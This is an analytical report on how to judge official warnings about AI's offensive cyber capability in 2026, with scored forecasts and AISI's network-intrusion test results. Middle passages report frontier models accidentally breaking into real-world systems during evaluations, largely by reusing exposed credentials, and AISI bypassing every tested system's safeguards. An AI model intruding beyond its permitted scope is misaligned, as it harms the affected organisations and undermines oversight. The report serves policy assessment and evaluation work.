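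*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply to Brito and Watkins on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called their conclusions incorrect. Brito and Watkins had accepted that the risks were real but objected to claims that the public could not verify. They gave Stuxnet, a computer worm that hit Iran's nuclear programme, as an example of the evidence they wanted. Researchers had taken apart its code and largely confirmed its effect on Iranian centrifuges. AISI's 2026 results come fairly close to that standard because the institute publishes its scores and the number of attempts, although outsiders can't repeat tests on a model with its safeguards off.

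Some motives for exaggeration are public-spirited. Security officials have spent years asking company boards to install updates faster and replace old software, and a frightening new model gives them another chance to make the case. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledged in June that their recommended actions were not new. An official who wants old weaknesses fixed would publicise almost any striking AI result, so this motive makes a warning weaker evidence of rapid capability growth, just as a selfish one would.

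Officials who have no wish to exaggerate may still repeat someone else's exaggeration. Most of the warnings of April 2026 relied on Anthropic's account of its own model, so the company's motives matter too.

### The missile gap

During the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy accused the Republican administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in long-range missiles. Brito and Watkins report that the US Air Force and its Strategic Air Command estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 missiles. The CIA's estimate at the time was 50. A large Soviet lead would have helped the Air Force argue for moving money from the Army and Navy into its own missiles.

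After the election, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took about three weeks to find that "the gap was in our favor". At the peak of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had 2,000 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had fewer than 100.

The Air Force's officers may have believed their figure, but it was 10 to 20 times the CIA's, and the Air Force expected to build the missiles. A reader who saw only the Air Force's estimate could not have known how far to discount it. Comparing estimates from bodies with different interests is a practical way to detect this kind of inflation.

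The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Soviet missiles were hidden in a closed country, but anyone can pay to use most frontier models, and several independent groups measure them. The Air Force was also warning about an enemy's weapons, whereas the companies that make AI models are often the ones with most to gain from an alarm about AI, and they also supply much of the evidence.

Claims about a rival's unseen progress are the closest modern parallel. In June, for example, Representative Garbarino claimed that China might be only weeks behind. But CAISI can check such claims by testing Chinese models once developers release them, as it did with DeepSeek's in May.

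### Reasons to stay silent

Security agencies often keep quiet to protect their sources or to hide flaws that engineers have not yet fixed. Routine testing can also be secret. *共和党斥AI危险论* (Li Dan, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the US Treasury in September to explain the government's secret, voluntary system for testing advanced models. Under such a system, officials could discover a dangerous ability without the public hearing of it.

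Financial authorities have to protect confidence in the banks. If a central bank announced that hackers could bring down a particular lender, customters might rush to withdraw their money, so its officials have reason to give warnings in private, as Bessent and Powell did in April. A specific public warning from a central bank would therefore be strong evidence that its staff were worried. The UK authorities' joint statement in May named no vulnerable firm and repeated existing advice, so it was not a specific warning.

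Governments also want their AI companies to succeed. According to the two senators, the White House's cyber office drafted a plan in May 2026 for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked any model it thought too risky. The plan became voluntary and narrower after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. The testing period was then cut from 90 days to 30 after the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly complained to President Trump. The senators relied on press reports and were arguing for stricter rules, so they also had a stake in the issue.

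*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. An American official who warns about AI in this climate risks annoying the White House, which makes the warning more informative. CAISI was reportedly under orders in June to stop publishing reports, so its silence is weak evidence of safety.

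Companies give AISI early access voluntarily, so it might hesitate to publish findings that would offend them. A finding that a model is exceptionally capable is unlikely to offend its developer, since it can help the company look like the leader, but a finding that the safeguards are weak is more awkward. AISI has nevertheless reported that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. That finding is more credible because publishing it went against AISI's interest in keeping access. Its capability results don't gain credibility in this way, so readers should judge them by the quality of the tests.

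### The Treasury's break with Anthropic

The law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and allowed six months to phase out existing uses. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unconditional use of its Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted to keep safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, FedScoop reported.

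Treasury Secretary Bessent then announced on 2 March that his department was "terminating all use of Anthropic products", as AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026) reports. He added that "no private company will ever dictate the terms of our national security". The department had mostly used Claude Code, a programming tool, for its software developers. Thirty-six days after the announcement, Bessent warned bank chiefs about Anthropic's newest model.

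Bessent is unlikely to have called the meeting as a favour to Anthropic, because his department had just stopped using its products. But the administration still had something to gain from the warning. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a story about its dangerous new model could have supported that label. However, Bessent and Powell met the bankers in private, which would have been a poor way to spread such a story.

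The break was over terms of use and did not reflect any judgement that Claude was a weak product, so Bessent could reject the company and fear its model without contradicting himself.

Bessent's record therefore makes it more likely that he was sincere, but adds little evidence that he was right. People usually check more carefully before saying something awkward, so a sincere warning is somewhat more likely to be true. But his hostility towards the company gave him no independent knowledge of its model.

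### The accusation against the companies

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggested that the warnings might help the companies financially and serve their political goals before the November midterm elections.

Some critics accuse the companies of wanting rules that will hold back competitors. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund, while pressing Congress to regulate AI. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that someone leaked a draft AI safety bill in October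 that Anthropic had given to congressional offices, which put the company on the defensive.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real reason Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a slowdown could be how quickly they were spending their investors' money.

Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of alarmism in a letter of 5 October. He saw a contradiction in preparing to sell shares to the public while warning that the technology might wipe out humanity. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the other accusations, because warnings of extinction are unlikely to make money if they put off investors.

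Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the company had argued for the ideas openly for months and that policymakers had wanted to see them written as legislation. Mowshowitz was unconvinced and thought the draft showed that Anthropic would settle for an unacceptable compromise. Amodei's September position on the wider charge of fearmongering was that the risks were real but did not require shutting everything down, according to Wallstreetcn.

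The company's behaviour gives some support to both sides. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, which lost it customers, and the official fear that Anthropic helped to create led in June to an order that took its newest models offline. If the senators' account is right, Anthropic also opposed mandatory testing in May, which a company that simply wanted more regulation would have had little reason to do. But mandatory tests of frontier models would have burdened Anthropic itself, so a cynic can reply that it wants only rules that suit it.

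These arguments about motive cannot establish what the models can do. It is more useful to ask how much evidence for an official warning would remain without the company's own account. For the April 2026 warnings, the remaining evidence is mainly AISI's tests.

### How accurate official judgements are

The best evidence from inside an intelligence service counts against the suspicion that officials' motives usually lead them to exaggerate their assessments. Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, and experts from outside the division later determined what had happened.

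The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts without a number, those with an unclear outcome and a few others, leaving 1,514. In 94% of these, the analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50%.

A stricter measure is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster for misplaced confidence:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

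Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who forecast the average rate of occurrence for every event would have scored 0.240, and the Canadian analysts scored 0.074. When Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts that used words such as "could" and "might", counting each as 50%, the score worsened only to 0.097.

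The analysts were also too cautious. Events they rated at 75% happened closer to 90% of the time. They were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, where a motive to exaggerate should have been strongest. Mandel and Barnes suggested that the analysts took care because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers. Their follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, and no sign that the analysts had done well mainly because the topics were easy.

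Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and reached a much less flattering result. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, or accepting claims that turn out to be untrue. Some of the judgements were predictions, such as the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by a certain date, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

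The difference in setting may explain much of the contrast. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own regions, consulted colleagues and had managers review their work. Friedman's officials answered set questions on a range of subjects. A formally reviewed NCSC assessment is more like the Canadian reports, while Senator Warner's remark about classified systems, or a governor's answer at a public event, is more like the answers Friedman's officials gave.

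Neither study tested public warnings about technology, which may be harder to get right. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had exceeded $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. That is a demanding standard, but the study judged the magazine much less accurate than the Canadian analysts. The analysts' record is a reason to take carefully reviewed intelligence forecasts seriously, but not to assume that AI forecasts from similar agencies will be right 94% of the time.

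### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People may stop listening to officials who warn too often, which would raise the level of danger at which a warning is worth issuing. Tornado researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect closely, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Their results conflict. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning and asked what they had done. A county's actual false-alarm rate helped predict whether people had protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Trainor and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of casualty records, which found that high false-alarm rates in a region raised the likelihood of deaths and injuries by 29% to 40%.

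In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that actual false-alarm rates for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been false. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, which would make their rates a poor measure of local experience and could hide a real effect of false alarms.

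An agency that held back every uncertain warning to protect its reputation could damage it anyway. According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond.

Sheltering from a tornado is quick and costs almost nothing, but replacing a bank's old software can take years, so company boards may tire of false alarms sooner than householders do. Betts gives an example from a similarly small, expert audience. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers when he was right.

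A cyber agency can lose credibility even when its advice works. If a board pays for urgent repairs and no attack follows, it may conclude that the warning was false, even though the repairs may have stopped the attackers or led them to go elsewhere.

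## Checking past official forecasts against what happened

Readers can also judge an agency by how accurate its past forecasts were. Since 2023, British officials have published a few forecasts that state an event, a probability and a deadline, enough to start a scorecard.

Each forecast needs separate scores for capability and for harm. Models may gain an ability by the forecast date without attackers using it much, so officials can underestimate capability and overestimate harm in the same document.

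In the verdicts below, a forecast was "too low" if officials gave an event less than even odds and it happened, and "too high" if they considered an event more likely than not and it didn't happen by the deadline.

### The UK government's forecasts to 2025

In an October 2023 paper, the UK Government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which meant a probability of 25% to 35%. The deadline is slightly vague because "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. Elsewhere in the paper, officials wrote of "the next 18 months", which ran to April 2025.

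The forecast was right on all of these readings. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April 2026, and even then the model started with access to the network. But April 2026 was only a few months after the latest possible deadline.

Officials were also right to think it "highly unlikely" (10% to 20%) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. DeepSeek's R1 came close enough in January 2025 to alarm Washington, but CAISI found in September that the best American models were still clearly ahead.

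The paper forecast that progress was "unlikely" to slow before 2025. Progress did not slow, and it sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Because the forecast addressed only a slowdown, readers who trusted it would have been no better prepared for a speed-up than for a steady pace.

Many of the other forecasts cannot be scored as right or wrong. Officials wrote that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, but did not say how likely this was or how large a proportion they meant. They also thought it almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, a forecast too broad for any outcome to refute.

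Their main judgement on harm was that AI would more likely amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones. According to HSToday, the NCSC's 2025 annual review found that attackers were using AI to improve existing tactics, not to create novel attacks. This supports the judgement, although the review comes from another part of the same government.

### The NCSC's forecasts of January 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Within that period, the number of "nationally significant" incidents it handled more than doubled, from 89 in the year to autumn 2024 to 204 in the year after, according to Kaye's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*.

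A rise in attacks isn't enough to show that the forecast was right, because the forecast concerned AI's effect on attacks, which can also rise because of a war, a new criminal gang or better reporting. The NCSC had written that increases in volume, complexity and impact "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that logic, the much lower count it published for the following year would implausibly indicate that attackers had stopped using AI effectively.

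The agency's forecasts about capability are easier to check. It considered more advanced uses of AI in cyber attacks "unlikely" before 2025, and AISI did not find a model that could complete its expert-level hacking tasks until April 2025.

The NCSC also expected AI to give attackers little or no help with lateral movement, which is getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, just before models became good at this kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, completed on average half the steps in AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. No public data show how much AI had helped real attackers with lateral movement by the end of the forecast period.

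The NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" throughout its assessment, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example of what it meant. Reasoning models fell short of that, so the assumption arguably held. But the assessment covers AI progress only for the case without a breakthrough, so it cannot serve as a warning of one.

### The May 2025 assessment

The most important forecast in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* was that attackers were "unlikely" to develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Officials had used the same probability term for a similar event in the 2023 paper, published nineteen months before, but with a deadline two years earlier.

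The NCSC's forecast was too low on capability. It had expected this kind of attack to need skilled people, but AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated network without human help. The network had no active defenders, so a strict reader could insist on a harder test before calling the attack "advanced".

The part of the forecast about harm cannot be judged yet. Its deadline has not passed, and the incidents the NCSC described in November were AI-assisted attacks, which people may still have directed.

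Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had accidentally broken into real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These intrusions show that an AI agent can break into a real organisation, but they weren't advanced attacks, and no criminal or hostile state was behind them.

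The NCSC did better on zero-day vulnerabilities. It judged that AI would "highly likely" improve skilled attackers' ability to find and exploit them by 2027. By September 2026, tests had shown that Claude Mythos Preview and Astra could do both.

The forecast was less accurate about who would have such abilities. It expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states with large investments and good training data would harness AI's full potential in advanced operations. Instead, American companies' general-purpose models reached such abilities first. By July 2026, Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer planned to release for download, could complete an attack that in April only Mythos Preview had completed.

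### The Five Eyes forecast of June 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies wrote that frontier AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months, but they gave no probability. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarised this as a warning that advanced models were "likely" to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Events could match that summary much more easily than the original forecast, so a check of the forecast should use the agencies' own words.

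Five and a half months later, the part of the statement about capability looks right. OpenAI judged 71 days after the statement that Astra had reached its Critical level, and AISI's December results followed. Readers still cannot check the agencies' comparison with "industry expectations".

It is not yet clear whether the part of the forecast about attacks was right. According to Martin, officials in November cited the surge of flaws that software makers were finding as evidence that the transformation was under way. The surge is good evidence that AI has changed how people find flaws. But the agencies had not named this measure in June, and forecasters who choose a measure afterwards can usually find one that supports their forecast.

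| Forecast | Made | Stated probability | Verdict on capability | Verdict on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | Oct 2023 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Right | Right, as far as is known |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | Oct 2023 | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Right | Not applicable |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Jan 2024 | Almost certain (95% or more) | Not applicable | Not yet decidable, as AI's share is unknown |
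| Attackers make more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Jan 2024 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Right | Right, as far as is known |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely (25–35%) | Too low | Not yet decidable |
| AI improves skilled attackers' use of zero-days by 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Right | Not yet decidable |
| AI leads to more attacks on unpatched systems by 2027 | May 2025 | Almost certain (95% or more) | Right | Not yet decidable |
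| Frontier AI transforms attack and defence within "months" | June 2026 | None | Right | Not yet decidable |

None of these forecasts has been judged too high. The officials deserve some credit for that, but another reason is that nobody can yet tell whether the alarming forecasts about harm were right.

The Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence, gives a rough total for the forecasts that have expired. Four of them used yardstick terms and had clear enough outcomes: fully automated hacking, open-source models overtaking commercial ones, a slowdown in progress and more advanced uses before 2025. None of the four events happened. Taking the middle of each range, the score is

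(0.30² + 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.30²) / 4 ≈ 0.073

This score is almost the same as the 0.074 that Mandel and Barnes found for Canadian intelligence analysts, but it is much less impressive. Officials expected none of the four events to happen within a year or two, and giving each a probability of zero would have earned a perfect score of 0. If the May 2025 forecast about automated attacks counts as settled because models can now carry them out in tests, it adds a squared error of 0.7², or 0.49, and raises the average to about 0.157. The record is too short to rank British officials against other forecasters, since one disputed verdict more than doubles their score.

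### Attacks and patches by late 2026

In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The number of nationally significant attacks fell 61% from 204 the year before, while models became much better at hacking.

The fall may not be real. In April 2026 the agency's head, Richard Horne, told a conference that it was still handling an average of about four nationally significant incidents a week (Daily Maverick, 2026). About 33 weeks of the reporting year had passed, so at that rate there would already have been more than 130 incidents, but the total for the whole year was 80. Horne may have been using the previous year's average, which was also about four a week, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Until the agency explains the difference,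 its figures are poor evidence that serious attacks became less common.

Other counts use different categories. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a figure for attacks on critical infrastructure that is more than twice the NCSC's annual total of nationally significant incidents. Mixing the two series could make attacks appear to have fallen or risen sharply. Neither count separates out the attacks that used AI.

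Attackers' methods had changed little. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a weakness in a remote service. AI can help with all of these, so attackers may have used it, but the familiar methods suggest that most didn't need a major new ability.

The change on the defenders' side was much clearer. Horne said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Martin had reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, he reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

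The flaws known as PHP2Shell were the most public test of these fears. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before sites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

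According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable by 26 October. This showed that attackers could use the flaws, but nobody had reported the feared mass exploitation in those first days.

The NCSC gave the first official sign of a change on 24 November, when it described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise could be the start of the harm officials had forecast. Attackers may also have been using AI in attacks they would have made anyway, or organisations may have become more alert to signs of AI after months of warnings.

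### Why harm may lag behind capability

The simplest explanation is delay, because attackers need time to get a new model, learn what it can do and build it into their tools. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days, so any long delay must come from how slowly attackers adopt the models.

Safeguards and restricted access would lengthen that delay. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards. The best open-weight model that AISI had tested by June was four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap held, attackers would have gained free access to models at the level of Mythos Preview at some point between August and November 2026. The NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, which fits that period, but one match in dates is weak evidence.

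Defenders may also have kept up. The British government tested frontier AI on its own networks in a pilot called Project DROMOS, which found hundreds of potential security issues. The pilot was planned for four weeks and later expanded. Software makers can use AI in the same way because they can test whether a suspected flaw can be exploited.

Installing the fixes is harder to automate. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that attackers' tools get a clear signal when they succeed, while defenders' tools often get none. Defenders also work on live systems, where a faulty patch can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. The NCSC's annual review found that even attackers linked to hostile states often used flaws that already had patches. Record numbers of patches therefore do not mean that the organisations using the software are safer, and a patch can even help attackers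 find the flaw in systems that nobody has updated.

Poor visibility could hide some of the harm. The NCSC knows about the incidents that victims report and the compromises it detects, but spies who break in quietly may go unnoticed for years. Even when investigators find an intrusion, they may not be able to tell whether AI wrote the code. The UK Government warned in 2023 that it would be hard to monitor how attackers adopted AI.

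Officials may also have overestimated the danger. If criminals already get into enough companies with stolen passwords, a model that finds obscure flaws may add little to their income. They still have to move stolen money and avoid arrest, and AI may help less with that. The number of attacks could then stay roughly level for years while models keep getting better at hacking.

These explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. If delay and safeguards are the main reasons, attacks should rise as freely available models improve. If the danger was overestimated, attacks should stay roughly at their current level. If defences worked, organisations that update their systems quickly should fare better than those that do not. If attacks went unnoticed, intrusions that began in 2026 should be discovered late.

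### How a heeded warning can look false

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts in a year and 8% succeed, giving 80 successful attacks. AI then helps them make 2,000 attempts, but organisations respond to a warning and halve the success rate to 4%. There are still 80 successful attacks, so someone looking only at the annual total could not tell that the danger had doubled and the warning was right.

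The same reasoning applies to how much a year without an attack should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, there is an 80% chance of a major attack within a year, and if it isn't real, there is no chance. A year in which nobody acts and no attack happens should then lower that probability from 50% to about 17%.

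Now suppose organisations act on the warning and prevent three-quarters of that risk, so that the chance of a major attack is 20% even if the danger is real. A year without a major attack should then lower the probability that the danger is real only to about 44%, because such a year was likely whether or not the danger was real.

Any official whose forecast fails can claim that people prevented the harm by heeding the warning, so that claim needs its own evidence. The best evidence comes from targets that did not act. In the PHP2Shell case, attackers broke into decoy servers that their owner had deliberately left unpatched. This supports the view that the danger was real and that the quick response prevented some harm. We can't tell from a few decoys how much harm it prevented, because we don't know whether attackers would have gone on to break into thousands of ordinary websites.

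Agencies could run this check routinely by publishing attack rates for patched and unpatched systems. If attacks are equally rare in both groups, the warning probably overstated the danger. If they are much more common in the unpatched group, the warning helped prevent some attacks, provided the two groups are otherwise similar.

### How other forecasters did

Officials underestimated AI capability, as did most other forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd found that events they predicted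 within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd was more bullish than most but still predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

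Todd attributed many of these errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. The NCSC made its May 2025 forecast about automated attacks in the same period and may have made the same mistake. If so, the agency's error and the superforecasters' share a cause and are not independent evidence that experts always underestimate AI.

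A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted. A preliminary update in July put the figure closer to 75%. Todd still counted the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But any review of a period of rapid progress will favour people who always predict fast progress, even though they would look reckless after a slowdown.

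Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point. Like the officials, they underestimated what models could do but were more accurate in expecting the wider world to change slowly. The comparison is loose because Todd's review doesn't score government forecasts. Still, it suggests that the common suspicion that official warnings exaggerate what AI can do has had little support since 2023.

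### Forecasts still to be scored

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review and a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028. Officials judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. They also judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends by then.

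The infrastructure forecast appears in several versions. It should be scored as "highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the British yardstick, with the end of 2028 as the most generous deadline. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* omits the probability and has the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) described such attacks as "likely", which would mean 55% to 75%.

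"AI-powered malware" is the hardest term to define. It could mean any malicious code that a model helped to write. The NCSC thought in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI for basic malware, so under this definition the forecast is almost certain to come true. The term could also mean malware that uses a model during the attack, for example to choose its next step, which would be a more demanding test. The forecast would clearly succeed if investigators found this second kind of malware in a ransomware attack on a British hospital, power company or water supplier. It would look too high if investigators examined several such attacks by the end of 2028 and found only conventional malware.

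The forecast about states will be harder to settle, because governments hide their operations and nobody has defined "routinely". Repeated public attributions, with technical evidence that AI did a substantial part of the work, would support it. Continued silence would be weak evidence against it, since the agencies may know of operations they cannot reveal.

Horne made an earlier forecast in a June lecture. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The forecast could be checked against the share of incidents that begin with an old, unpatched flaw, if the NCSC publishes that share each year and defines "at scale".

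In November, Horne also said there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not on the yardstick, and Horne did not say which incidents or how many months. Nationally significant incidents rose by 115, or 129%, between 2024 and 2025. For a larger increase from a base of 80, the NCSC would have to record at least 196 in a year. An unprecedented rise could therefore still leave the total below the 204 recorded in 2025.

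A fair test of Horne's forecast would use the NCSC's next annual figures, for the year to August 2027, with the same definitions as in 2026. At least 196 nationally significant incidents would support it, especially if a growing share began with software flaws, since he blamed the danger on AI's ability to find and exploit old weaknesses. A rise that came mostly from phishing would match the number he forecast without supporting his explanation. If the total stayed near 80 and unpatched systems fared no worse than patched ones, his forecast would have been too high.

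## A full assessment of one warning: the NCSC's statement of 1 December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Peter Haigh of the NCSC published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. On the same day, AISI published the test results that prompted the post and disclosed a mistake in the test's setup. A reader can therefore apply every check to this warning.

### What the NCSC claimed

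Haigh's title describes growth as a step change, or sudden rise, but his subtitle on the NCSC website refers to "unrelenting progress", which suggests a steady climb. KBY Technologies reports that in the text he called the test result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

The post contains other claims too, and they differ in how easily events could prove them wrong.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
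|---|---|---|
| AI's offensive cyber capability has taken a major step change | Growth | Models from the spring doing as well on the same test |
| The newest models may be able to break into some British company networks, which Haigh called "possible – perhaps likely" | Level | Almost nothing, because Haigh did not say how many networks |
| Such attacks would likely be detectable | Expected harm | Tests in which models get past an alert security team |
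| Comparable capability will likely reach open models during 2027 | Spread | No open-weight model matching these results by the end of 2027 |

"Possible – perhaps likely" is not a term on the British probability yardstick, where "likely" means 55% to 75%. Readers can't tell from the phrase whether Haigh put the chance above or below 50%.

The forecast about open models is easier to score, and it is cautious. The NCSC relied on AISI's work suggesting that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first of the two successful models, on 3 September 2026. If that lag holds, an open model should match it between January and March 2027. The forecast would fail only if the lag grew to about 16 months.

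Haigh also cautioned that the test was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", a caveat missing from the title.

### The Zero Energy test

The NCSC was openly responding to AISI's results on a new cyber range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, explains that the team wanted to know whether models could find their own way into a company network that experts had tried to secure.

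Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin. They took five months to design, build and secure it. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it left none in this one, so a model could not succeed just by finding the solution the range's designers had in mind.

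AISI ran three OpenAI models on the range, all with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Released | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Even if that run is counted as a failure, the model succeeded in 11 of 12. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%. That model was clearly reliable on this network, although 12 runs are too few to rule out an occasional failure.

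GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some journalists compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks. The useful comparison would be with human experts attacking the same network.

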